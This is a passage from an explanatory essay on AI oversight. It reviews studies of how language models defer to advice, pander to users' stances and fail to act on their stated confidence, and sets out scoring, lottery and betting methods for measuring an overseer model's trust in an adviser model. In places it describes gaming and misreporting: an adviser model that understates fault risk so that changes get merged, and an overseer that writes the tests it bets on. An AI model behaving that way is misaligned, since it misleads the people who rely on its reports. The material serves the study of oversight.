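Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used most of these controls. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, by asking it which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then gave it advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50 per cent (chance) to 100 per cent. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, opposed it or was blank, and the first answer was either visible or hidden. Gemma answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

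The experimenters read Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after rescaling them to match how often it was right. This gives a starting point from which to calculate what an ideal Bayesian observer would do. Suppose the model is 0.80 confident in its first answer, and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy picks the other option. The ideal confidence in the first answer is now

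(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.63.

If the adviser agrees instead, the ideal confidence is 0.90.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's after opposing advice and 1.10 times as far after supporting advice. In this example, a shift 2.58 times too large would lower a model's confidence in its first answer from 0.80 to 0.37 and make it switch, when it should have kept that answer with somewhat less confidence.

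An ideal observer changes its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The next table compares this threshold with the confidence below which Gemma changed its answer more than half the time.

| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

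Advice with 50 per cent accuracy on a two-option question (the top row) is no better than a coin toss and deserves no weight, yet it was usually enough to change Gemma's answer when Gemma's confidence was below 0.77. Some of this switching had nothing to do with the advice, since the reported averages imply that Gemma changed its answer in roughly one case in eight when the advice was blank and its first answer was hidden. But it switched far more often after opposing advice, in 85 per cent of cases averaged over all the stated accuracies.

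Trials in which an ideal observer would hardly change its confidence can inflate ratios like 2.58. A simple difference avoids this problem and still shows a large error. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its hidden first answer was on average 0.30 lower than it should have been.

Gemma switched much less often when its first answer was visible, in only 39 per cent of cases after opposing advice. Its confidence was on average 0.09 above the ideal. But showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence by about 0.21 even when the advice was blank. After subtracting this boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice still moved Gemma twice as far as it should have. The two large errors nearly cancelled out, so a developer who tested only with the answer visible could have concluded that the deference weight was about right.

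The extra stubbornness disappeared when the experimenters told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, so it seems to favour its own answers rather than any answer it can see. GPT-4o showed both errors too. These models are old, so the exact ratios probably don't apply to current systems, but the experimental design can still be used to test them.

### The source's label

Kumaran and colleagues always told the model how accurate the adviser was, but often an overseer knows only what kind of source it has. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested how much the kind of source matters. They gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement, with 300 questions of each type. They added to the prompt that one, three, five or nine sources had all given a certain answer, and labelled the sources as friends, human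 experts or other language models. That answer was right half the time, whatever the label.

The next table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had all given it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The figures for friends were within about two percentage points of those for language models. The models being tested would have given some of these wrong answers anyway. They got about 10 to 12 per cent of the reading questions wrong without advice, so nine mistaken language models raised the error rate on the reading questions by only about five percentage points, and nine mistaken experts raised it by about 25.

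Bajaj and Tiganj also gave models opposing answers from a single expert and a single language model. When the models changed their original answer, they moved towards the expert in 81 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the type of question. When a friend replaced the expert, they moved towards the friend in only 28 to 40 per cent.

This result shows that a label alone can more than double how often a model follows a wrong answer. If a company renamed its code-review adviser "senior security engineer", the deference weight might rise even though the adviser's record had not changed. The models' preference for experts may still have been reasonable, because experts usually do know more and nobody had told the models that these ones were right only half the time.

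Counting changed answers can also miss part of the effect. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj measured log-odds on the reading questions. Nine mistaken experts moved the log-odds 7.97 towards the wrong answer, nine language models 3.70, and nine friends 2.31. Language models had more influence than friends, although the error rates for the two were almost the same.

We can judge whether these shifts are excessive by working out how accurate the sources would have to be to justify them. If the nine answers were independent, a shift of 7.97 would be right for experts who were each correct 71 per cent of the time. The equivalent figures are 60 per cent for the language models and 56 per cent for the friends. None of these is an extreme level of trust in one source. But nine language models might well share the same training data and the same mistakes, in which case they deserve much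 less than nine times the weight of one.

### Following a stance that carries no evidence

An overseer may also defer to someone who has offered no evidence. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure how far a model's expressed opinion follows the opinion the user seems to hold. They wrote 349 claims about the world and had language models generate 32 prompts for each, ranging from sceptical to credulous. Other models then judged the credence expressed in each prompt and each reply. They filtered out any prompt that introduced new evidence.

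For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

log-odds of the reply's credence = α + β × log-odds of the prompt's credence.

The intercept α accounts for some claims being more plausible than others. The slope β is how far the reply moves for each step in the user's stance, and the score is the average slope multiplied by 100. If a model has a score of 28 and is undecided when the user is neutral, it would express a credence of 0.40 to a user at 0.20 and 0.60 to a user at 0.80.

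Scores for current leading models ranged from +1 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Every model scored higher when the prompt assigned a task instead of asking a question. Claude Fable 5 rose to +19 and GLM-5.2 to +70. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which accuracy clearly mattered, such as one in which a doctor asserts that a patient is at no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge.

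The right score here is close to zero, because the claims concern public matters on which the user is unlikely to know something that the model doesn't. The right score for the code-review adviser is not close to zero, because the adviser's credence is itself evidence. A developer could still use the method by keeping the adviser's report fixed and varying only the wording of the request. An overseer told "this change is clearly safe, write the approval note" should express the same credence in a fault as one that receives a neutral request.

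The ranking of the models is more reliable than the scores. The order stayed largely the same when Botas and colleagues replaced the judges or used prompts from only one of the two generating models. But on the task prompts, one judge scored every model 6 to 34 points higher than the other did. A low score also isn't enough to show good judgement because, as the researchers point out, a model that never changed its mind would score zero.

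### How a model combines advice with its own opinion

These experiments all measure the total effect of advice. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, separate it into two parts. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, and propose that advice changes a model's probabilities according to

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) · exp(φ(y)).

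Here q(y) is the probability the model gives to an answer y before it receives advice, and p(y) is the probability afterwards. The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The exponent 1 + a determines how much the model's earlier opinion still counts. The *tilt* φ is the push the advice gives to the answer it proposes, and is zero for all other answers.

The formula is easier to read in log-odds. If v is the proposed answer and y is any other,

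ln[p(v)/p(y)] = (1 + a) · ln[q(v)/q(y)] + φ(v).

The model multiplies its original log-odds by 1 + a and then adds the tilt.

The exponent is exactly 1 for an ideal Bayesian, who adds new evidence to an earlier belief and still counts that belief in full, however reliable the source is. A more reliable source should increase the tilt and leave the exponent unchanged. Kawada and Kellis measured exponents between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models on multi-step arithmetic, so all nine discarded a good part of what they had already worked out.

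To estimate the exponent, the researchers suggested several wrong answers to the same problem. For each one, they compared the log-probability gap between the wrong answer and the correct answer before and after the suggestion. The exponent is the fraction of the original differences among these gaps that remains after the suggestion.

Kawada and Kellis illustrate the problem with the sum 4 × 28 + 15. The answer is 127, but a calculator gives 137. Checking the last digit would catch an answer of 138, but it won't catch 137 because that digit is correct.

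Suppose that the model initially considers 127 twice as likely as 137 and 200 times as likely as 138. The calculator is right 90 per cent of the time, and when the true answer is 127, its errors are split evenly between 137 and 138. It would report 137 with a probability of 0.90 if the answer were 137 and 0.05 if the answer were 127. The correct tilt after a report of 137 therefore multiplies the odds of 137 against 127 by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and a report of 138 multiplies the odds of 138 against 127 by the same factor.

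| Calculator reports | Odds against 127 before | After, with exponent 1 | After, with exponent 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1 to 2 | 9 to 1 | 13.6 to 1 |
| 138 | 1 to 200 | 1 to 11 | 2.2 to 1 |

An ideal Bayesian would accept 137, because the calculator is usually right and 137 was already plausible, but would reject 138. The model with an exponent of 0.4 accepts both. The low exponent reduces accuracy most when the model had good reason to assign the proposed answer a low probability.

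The calculation also shows why one level of trust per source isn't enough. A report deserves less weight if it matches an error the source is likely to make. If only one in a hundred of the calculator's errors were 137, the correct tilt would multiply the odds by 900 instead of 18.

A low exponent could also help explain why opposing advice moved Gemma so much further than supporting advice. It pulls the model's confidence towards 0.50, which adds to the effect of opposing advice and works against supporting advice. For a model that starts at 0.80 and hears from an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy, an exponent of 0.65 and a tilt 1.7 times the correct size would reproduce both ratios that Kumaran and colleagues found. This calculation covers only one starting point, and the two studies used different models and questions, but it suggests that a developer should estimate the exponent and the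 tilt separately. Lowering the trust setting for the adviser might reduce the tilt without changing the exponent.

The exponent also depends on how the advice is presented. It was between 0.30 and 0.85 when a user suggested the answer, but between 0.00 and 0.44 when the same answer came as the output of a tool. The 0.00 was for Gemma-4-E4B, which gave its earlier opinion no weight. All nine models adopted a wrong answer more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe". Kawada and Kellis note that anyone who can write the text can claim to have used a calculator.

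Although the models gave their own opinions too little weight, they adopted plausible errors more often than implausible ones. When someone suggested Gemma-4-31B's own most common mistake, the model adopted it 65 per cent of the time, but it adopted comparable wrong answers only 6 per cent of the time. Two systems built on the same model are likely to share common mistakes, so it is risky to use them as overseer and adviser.

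The law is an approximation. In the experiments, some of the tilt spread to answers close to the proposed one, including the correct answer.

### The same adviser can help one overseer and harm another

Kawada and Kellis also compared problems that models could rarely solve alone with problems that they usually could. For each problem, they suggested a wrong answer close to the right one. This raised the models' accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 per cent on the problems they rarely solved, but cut it from 76.3 to 22.4 per cent on the problems they usually solved.

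A wrong answer can help a model that would otherwise be guessing, because it can show roughly where the correct answer lies. The tilt toward the wrong answer spreads to nearby answers and can reach the correct one. If the model already had the right answer, changing it can only make the result worse.

How reliable an adviser has to be therefore depends on the overseer. Let G be the overseer's accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy after correct advice, and P₋ its accuracy after wrong advice. If the adviser is right a fraction r of the time, the overseer's accuracy with advice is rP₊ + (1 − r)P₋. As long as correct advice leaves it more accurate than wrong advice does, consulting the adviser helps when

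r > (G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋).

Suppose that correct advice would bring accuracy to 95 per cent on both kinds of problem. On the easier problems, the adviser would have to be right more than (0.763 − 0.224)/(0.95 − 0.224) = 74 per cent of the time to improve the overseer's accuracy. On the harder problems, the threshold is below zero, so even an adviser that was always wrong in this way would help. An adviser that was right 70 per cent of the time would greatly improve the overseer's results on the harder problems and slightly worsen them on the easier ones.

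An ideal Bayesian that knew the adviser's reliability would never expect to do worse by listening, because it could always give the advice less weight. These models can do worse because they don't reduce the weight enough when they already know the answer. For all nine models, a fixed rule for each source was worse than a rule that also depended on the model's competence on the problem.

However, a fixed rule often reduced accuracy only slightly. Always consulting an adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time lowered accuracy by 0 to 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting it only when that helped, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. A developer who can't estimate the overseer's competence on each problem should usually let the overseer see advice this good.

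### Checking an answer and using it

An overseer could avoid much of this harm by checking the advice before using it. Kawada and Kellis tested whether models do this, using logic puzzles in which the model must choose values that satisfy a long list of conditions. These puzzles are hard to solve, but the model can check a proposed solution just by going through the conditions.

In some trials, the models had to solve a puzzle after receiving a suggested solution that broke at least one condition. In separate trials, they had to judge whether the same suggestion was valid. When they had room to work through the conditions, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90 per cent of the bad suggestions. But when solving the puzzles, the models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the suggestions they had rejected as judges. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, rejected every bad suggestion when judging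 but adopted all of them when solving.

One reason for caution is that the models made the two decisions in separate conversations, so they weren't knowingly contradicting a verdict they could see. Another is that the test with room to work used only bad suggestions, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100 per cent. A separate test on individual conditions, which included valid cases, suggests that most of the models could tell valid from invalid, though some were much better at it than others. A model that can't find a solution also has nothing better to offer than the one it was given, and the smallest model solved only 2.6 per cent of the puzzles alone.

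The gap also appeared in physics and biology problems. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and problem type, the model adopted more than 80 per cent of the wrong answers it had rejected when judging them separately. The gap was smaller when checking was very easy, such as when the model only had to compare two strands of DNA position by position.

More reasoning helped one model, Gemma-4-31B, reject wrong answers. It adopted 93 per cent of them when it had to reply briefly. When it could reason first, it adopted 45 per cent in the third of cases where it reasoned least and 21 per cent in the third where it reasoned most. Most of the other models added little reasoning when allowed to, so allowing a model to reason is not enough.

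A developer therefore can't assume that an overseer that is good at finding faults will also resist a bad recommendation, and needs to test both on the same items. Kawada and Kellis recommend making sure that the result of a required check can change the action. In the code-review example, the company could run the overseer's check in a separate conversation without the adviser's report, and have ordinary software block any merge that fails the check.

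## Eliciting the weight with scores, prices and bets

The judge-adviser procedure infers the deference weight from how far an overseer moves its estimate toward the adviser's. A developer could also ask the overseer to rate its trust in the adviser from 1 to 100. This is quick, but a rating of 80 is no easier to check against the adviser's record than a vague phrase. The rating also has no consequences, so the overseer has no reason to work out a careful answer instead of repeating what people usually say about such systems.

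Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared ratings with bets. In mid-2024, they had eight language models rate how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. On average, every model rated the experts higher, by 5 to 31 points. For six of the tasks, the researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and the expert was the better one in half the trials. Most models now favoured the algorithm, often even when the expert had the better record. When the task was to predict student performance, they chose the algorithm 70 per cent of the time.

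The ratings and the bets can reasonably differ, because the rating question included no track record. One can think well of cardiologists in general and still bet on an algorithm that has just outperformed one. But betting against the better record is a mistake. When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the bets were much more accurate and the ratings no longer favoured humans on average.

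A better question has a correct answer and rewards the overseer for giving it. A method of asking is *incentive-compatible* if the respondent does best by answering truthfully. Suppose the adviser reports 0.90, which we treat as a verdict that the change is faulty. Let p be the overseer's credence, after hearing this, that the verdict is right. The overseer started at 0.20, so a developer who learns p can calculate the overseer's weight of advice as (p − 0.20)/0.70. For an overseer that knows the adviser's record, p is 0.80.

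### Scoring the stated probability

One way to find out p is to have the overseer state a probability s that the verdict is right, and then pay it according to a proper score. Suppose the payment is

100 × [1 − (s − x)²],

where x is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. An overseer with p = 0.80 expects to receive 84 if it states 0.80, 83 if it states 0.90, 80 if it states 1 and 75 if it states 0.50.

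This assumes that the overseer cares only about its average payment. Stating 0.80 pays 96 if the verdict is right but only 36 if it is wrong, while stating 0.50 pays 75 either way. A risk-averse overseer may prefer the certain 75. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives a similar example and describes earlier work showing that risk-averse respondents move their reports towards 0.5. If the overseer is moderately risk-averse, so that the value it places on a payment grows with the square root of the amount, it does best to state 0.74 rather than 0.80. A developer who took 0.74 as the overseer's actual probability would calculate a weight of 0.77 instead of 0.86.

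If the developer knows how the overseer values money, it can adjust the payments to cancel the distortion. In this case, it would pay in proportion to the square of the usual score, so that taking the square root recovers the usual score. Without that knowledge, payments that depend only on the report and the outcome can generally reveal only whether the overseer thinks the verdict is more likely right than wrong. Liu and Saona attribute this result to the economist Nicolas Lambert.

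A proper score may also give the overseer too little incentive to check the adviser's record. Suppose the overseer doesn't know whether the verdicts in the top group were right 80 or 60 per cent of the time and considers the two equally likely. Without checking, it would state 0.70. Checking would raise its expected payment by only 1, so it won't check if doing so costs more.

Liu and Saona work out which rules give the strongest incentive to check. Under one type of optimal rule, the payments depend only on whether the verdict is right and whether the report is above or below the overseer's starting estimate. For a risk-neutral overseer, one such rule pays 100 for a right verdict and nothing for a wrong one if s is above 0.70. If s is below 0.70, it pays 57 for a right verdict and 100 for a wrong one. Checking the record is now worth about 7. But the overseer gets the same payment for stating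 0.71 as for stating 0.99, so it has no reason to report the exact figure, even though it has a strong reason to find it out.

### The matching lottery

The developer can avoid the problem of risk aversion by offering a single fixed prize and varying only the chance of winning it. This is a form of the *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method*, which economists introduced in 1964 to find out how much people would pay for something. It has three steps:

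1. The overseer states a probability s that the verdict is right.
2. A computer draws a number r at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. If r is at most s, the overseer wins the prize if the verdict is right. If r is greater than s, it wins with chance r, whatever the verdict.

The draw is at most s with probability s, and the overseer then wins with chance p. The higher draws add the integral of r from s to 1, which is (1 − s²)/2. The total chance of winning is therefore

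sp + (1 − s²)/2.

Its derivative with respect to s is p − s. This is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above p, so the overseer is most likely to win when it states s = p. The next table gives the results for p = 0.80.

| Stated probability | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.775 |
| 0.70 | 0.815 |
| 0.80 | 0.820 |
| 0.90 | 0.815 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 |

Lying doesn't help the overseer. Suppose it thinks the verdict has a 0.80 chance of being right but states 0.90, and the computer draws 0.85. The prize now depends on the verdict, so the overseer has what it thinks is a 0.80 chance of winning, when stating 0.80 would have given it a 0.85 chance. If it states 0.70 and the computer draws 0.75, it gets a 0.75 chance instead of 0.80.

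The overseer either wins the prize or doesn't, so it wants the best chance of winning even if it dislikes risk. Liu and Saona note that randomising over fixed prizes can elicit exact probabilities from respondents whose attitude to risk is unknown.

However, small errors barely reduce the chance of winning. That chance is (1 + p²)/2 − (s − p)²/2, so a misstatement of 0.1 lowers it by only half a percentage point, which is worth 50 cents if the prize is $100.

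This makes the answer sensitive to any outside interest. For example, the developer might let the overseer skip some checks if it states that it trusts the adviser. If the prize is worth V to the overseer and each unit of stated trust is worth k, its best answer is p + k/V. If the prize is worth 100 and every extra 0.1 of stated trust is worth 1, then k is 10, and an overseer with p = 0.80 will state 0.90. Making the prize ten times as valuable would reduce the distortion to 0.01.

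A stake in the verdict can also distort the overseer's answer. If the overseer already gets a bonus whenever the adviser is right, the prize may be worth less to it in those cases. If the prize is worth half as much then as when the adviser is wrong, the overseer's best answer falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

The procedure is also easy to misunderstand. An overseer that thinks s is a bid may state a low number, hoping for a bargain. The developer can test for this by first running the lottery on an event with a known probability, such as drawing a red ball from an urn where 70 of 100 balls are red. If the overseer doesn't state 0.70, its answers about the adviser aren't reliable either.

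### The price of advice

The original Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method measures how much the overseer would pay for the adviser's reports. The overseer names the highest price it would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named one, the overseer buys the reports at the drawn price. Otherwise, it buys nothing. The overseer does best to name what the reports are worth to it, because the price it names affects whether it buys them but not how much it pays for them.

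At stakes of 50 and 50, the overseer would score 0 on its own and 4,500 with the adviser's reports, so the reports are worth 4.5 per change over the 1,000 changes. An overseer that believed the adviser's 0.90 would expect to score 40 on each of the 150 changes it blocked, or 6,000 in total, and so would pay up to 6 per change. If the overseer offered 6, the developer could conclude that it trusts these reports too much.

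The price also depends on how useful the advice is. At stakes of 75 and 25, the same reports are worth 9 per change to an overseer that reads them correctly. At 15 and 85, they are worth nothing to that overseer, because it would never block a change with a 0.80 chance of a fault. An overseer that believed the reported chance of 0.90 would still pay up to 0.75.

The price also reflects trust only in reports that could change the decision. At stakes of 50 and 50, the overseer doesn't block changes that the adviser rates at 0.05 or 0.30, so it could misjudge how many of these are faulty and still name the right price. A risk-averse overseer would name too low a price, because acting on the advice means giving up a certain 0 for a gamble between 50 and −50. An overseer that gains from blocking faulty changes but loses nothing from blocking sound ones would block everything, so it would pay nothing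 for the advice, however much it trusted the adviser.

The method also assumes that the overseer knows what the advice is worth. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) shows that it can fail when finding this out takes effort, as it does for consumers who haven't tried a new product. The paper proposes that respondents, before naming their own prices, bet on the average price the group will name, with a proper score rewarding accurate predictions. If the reward is large enough, respondents learn about the product until their remaining errors are uncorrelated, and these errors average out in a large group.

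The betting round is less useful for measuring deference, because a single overseer has no group to predict. Copies of the same model would form a group, but they might share an error that none of them could discover. It is simpler to let the overseer try the adviser's reports on some past changes before it names a price.

### Bets at the adviser's odds

The developer can also offer the overseer bets at the adviser's own odds. If a ticket pays 1 when a change is faulty, a report of 0.90 implies a price of 0.90. An overseer willing either to buy or to sell at this price has a credence of 0.90, which means that it gives the adviser a weight of 1. But only 80 per cent of these changes are faulty, so anyone who knows this can profit on average by selling it tickets. The overseer would lose an average of 0.10 per ticket, or 15 in total if it bought one for each of the 150 changes. This loss is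 expected but not certain, unlike the loss in the sure-loss tests that reveal incoherent credences.

A single bet shows only whether the overseer's credence is above or below the price. The developer can narrow the range by offering tickets at several prices and seeing where the overseer stops buying. The matching lottery lets the developer ask about every price at once.

The size of the overseer's bet depends on its attitude to risk as well as its credence, so a developer cannot infer the credence from the bet alone. An overseer that wants the highest average winnings should bet everything on the side it thinks is underpriced, so its bet reveals only which side that is. An overseer that wants the highest average logarithm of its wealth should use the *Kelly criterion*. If its credence p in an event is below the price m, it should bet a fraction (m − p)/m of its money against the event. Suppose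 the event is that the change is unsound, the price is 0.90 and the overseer's credence is 0.80. With 100 to bet, it should bet 11 that the change is sound. A developer who knows that it uses this rule can calculate the credence of 0.80 from the bet of 11. But a more cautious overseer with the same credence might bet half as much, and the same calculation would then give 0.85.

The offer of a bet can also be evidence. Someone eager to sell tickets at 0.90 may know that the change is sound. The developer can keep the offer from revealing such information by having the overseer name a price before a coin toss decides whether it buys or sells. The overseer must also have no control over the outcome. If it writes the tests that determine which changes count as faulty, it can make sure it wins its bets.

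### How people bet after confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used bets to study how people's trust in an AI system changes over time. They showed each participant 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated system and the system's confidence in it. The participant judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result. The questions were about made-up facts, because in an earlier version participants had looked up the answers to win more money.

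In one group, the system's confidence was informative throughout. In another, the system answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with 70 to 100 per cent confidence. After these five errors, the second group bet an average of 5 cents per question and earned 4.0 cents, compared with 7 cents and 5.2 cents in the first group. Although the system's confidence was again as informative as before, participants who had seen the errors were still betting less over the last 20 questions. Five right answers with low confidence had a smaller effect. Confident errors in mathematics also lowered bets on trivia questions, and vice versa, but by less than they lowered bets on questions of the same type.

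This experiment shows that a few confident errors can have a lasting effect, but we can't convert the bets into deference weights. Participants won or lost the amount they bet. Anyone who thought their judgement was more likely right than wrong, and who cared only about average winnings, should have bet the full 10 cents every time. Average bets of 5 or 7 cents therefore probably reflect caution or a misunderstanding of the odds as well as confidence. Participants also bet on their own judgement, not on the system, so someone who was certain the system was wrong should have bet 10 cents too.

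### What a stake means to a language model

These methods all assume that the respondent wants to be paid. People in experiments can keep the money they win, but a language model can't spend it. A stake can affect a model only through the prompt or through training. The prompt can offer points or dollars, which works only if the model chooses as someone who wanted them would. In training, the developer can use the score as a reward, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely in future.

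Naming a stake in the prompt has some effect. In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (2022), an early OpenAI model playing trust games with a human trusted the human more often when the incentives were real than when they were hypothetical, but the size of the stakes made no difference. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, hedged in 3 or 4 of 24 runs when the prompt rewarded caution and in 1 of 24 when it rewarded confidence. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), removing the payments from the prompt barely changed how consistent GPT's choices were, while much larger stakes made Qwen, an Alibaba model, choose less consistently.

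The size of a model's bet can indicate how reliable its judgement is, even when the money is imaginary. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), betting a fictional currency didn't make models significantly more accurate, but bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99 per cent of the time, while very small bets were much less reliable.

A model's choices reveal its credence, however, only if it also responds to a change in the stakes by the right amount. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting models either answer a question or abstain. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining scored 0. A model with confidence c has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ if it answers, so it should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty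 of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often they answered. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the models made the choice their stated confidence called for in only 12 to 62 per cent of cases when the penalty was 10 or more.

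The researchers then applied the threshold rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence. This improved every model's score on the exam, and they conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. But the stated confidence was so inflated that, even with the correct rule, all ten scores were still negative, while always abstaining would have scored 0.

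In training, a proper score can work much as the theory describes. If the reward is based on the Brier score, training should push a model towards stating probabilities that match how often the verdicts are right. This doesn't depend on the model having preferences. But the score directly rewards only the stated probability, so a model could learn to state 0.80 for the adviser's top group and still block those changes as often as before, unless the developer also rewards it for blocking the right ones.

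### When stated confidence and actions disagree

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of seven models with their actions. It measured confidence by asking the model for a number, by reading the probabilities the model assigned to "true" and "false", or by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the answer stayed the same.

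In the first task, the models had $100 to bet on each of 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The prompt included the market's probability, an instruction to bet according to the model's own estimate, and a statement that no real money was involved. No model chose the side favoured by its measured confidence in more than 79 per cent of cases, and the GPT models chose the opposite side in most cases.

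Misunderstanding betting doesn't explain this result for most of the models. In an earlier test with a fair coin and unfair odds, six of the seven always bet on the correct side, even though one of the worked examples in the prompt recommended a bet of $13.30 where the Kelly criterion gives $40. Deference to the market doesn't explain it either, because a model that moved part of the way towards the market's probability should bet less, but on the same side. Random variation could explain some of the reversals in cases where the model and the market nearly agreed.

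In the second task, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct. They tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was mostly moderate, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure there was almost none.

The third task is the closest to deference. After a model answered a question, the user told it the answer was wrong, without giving evidence. A consistent model should keep its answer more often when it is more confident. Pal and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model always keeps its answer more often at higher confidence and 0 if there is no relationship. The next table gives the average correlations over four sets of questions, with confidence measured by the probabilities of "true" and "false".

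| Model | Correlation between confidence and keeping the answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 |

These models are old, but the results show that good calibration doesn't guarantee consistent actions. Across all tasks, the correlation between how well calibrated a model was and how consistently it acted averaged only 0.17, although seven models are too few for a precise estimate.

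Repeated sampling was the most consistent with the models' actions, averaging 0.61, compared with 0.47 for answer probabilities and 0.36 for stated numbers. But this isn't a fair comparison, because Pal and colleagues used sampling only in the third task and only with the three open-weight models. In that task, which didn't include stated numbers, answer probabilities averaged 0.41 for the same three models, so sampling still did better.

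The gap between confidence and actions may exist because the methods fail to measure the confidence that the model acts on, or because the model has no single level of confidence that guides all its actions. Pal and colleagues think that both probably contribute. If the second explanation is right, an overseer may have a different deference weight for each kind of task, and a better question won't reveal a single underlying weight.

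*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason not to treat a model's stated confidence purely as an estimate of whether its answer is right. Models answered questions, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to commit to each answer or abstain. Their stated confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, the probability assigned to the chosen answer predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. This probability was higher for a randomly picked right answer than for a randomly picked wrong one 62 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 51 to 68 per cent for stated confidence.

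Kumaran found that models are more likely to abstain when their confidence is low. This and the finding by Wang and colleagues that models don't act on their stated confidence can both be true, because a model that responds to its confidence in this way may still not abstain more often when the penalty for a wrong answer rises.

The right measure therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. To predict whether the overseer will block a change, the developer should use the overseer's past decisions in the same setting. If the overseer states 0.80 for the top group but blocks those changes at stakes of 15 and 85, the company loses 750 regardless of the stated number. To estimate how likely the adviser's verdict is to be right, the developer should use the measure that has best predicted outcomes. It can then apply a fixed rule to that estimate instead of letting the overseer decide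 whether to block the change.

An overseer's actions aren't always a better guide to its credence than its words. Blocking a change at stakes of 15 and 85 suggests a credence above 0.85, but only if the overseer takes the stakes into account. The developer can test this by changing the stakes. An overseer with a credence of 0.90 should stop blocking at stakes of 5 and 95, where blocking is worthwhile only at a credence above 0.95. If it blocks the same changes whatever the stakes, its decisions are not evidence of any particular credence.

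## Keeping the adviser honest when its report decides the action

A deference weight is right only while the adviser's ratings match outcomes the way they did when the weight was set. The company may have learned from past changes that 30 per cent of those the adviser rates at 0.30 are faulty. If it then starts using these ratings to decide which changes to merge or block, an adviser that gains from merged changes has a reason to give lower ratings.

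Suppose the company scores the adviser with the Brier rule, merges a change without further review if the reported fault risk is at most 0.25, and otherwise blocks it. If the adviser's credence that the change is faulty is 0.35, its expected penalty is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 for reporting 0.35 and 0.2375 for reporting 0.25. Understating the risk raises the expected penalty by only 0.01, so the adviser gains by doing it whenever it values approval at more than that.

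Smaller lies carry an even smaller penalty, because the penalty is the square of the misstatement. In the code-review example, lowering the reports of 0.30 to 0.25 would add a penalty of 0.0025 per report. The company would then merge all 150 of these changes, 45 of them faulty. It might not notice, because accurate reports of 0.25 would lead to 37 or 38 faults on average, and 45 is within the normal range of chance. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that the number of outcomes needed to detect a misstatement grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a misstatement half as large takes about four times as many outcomes.

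### Moving the bar

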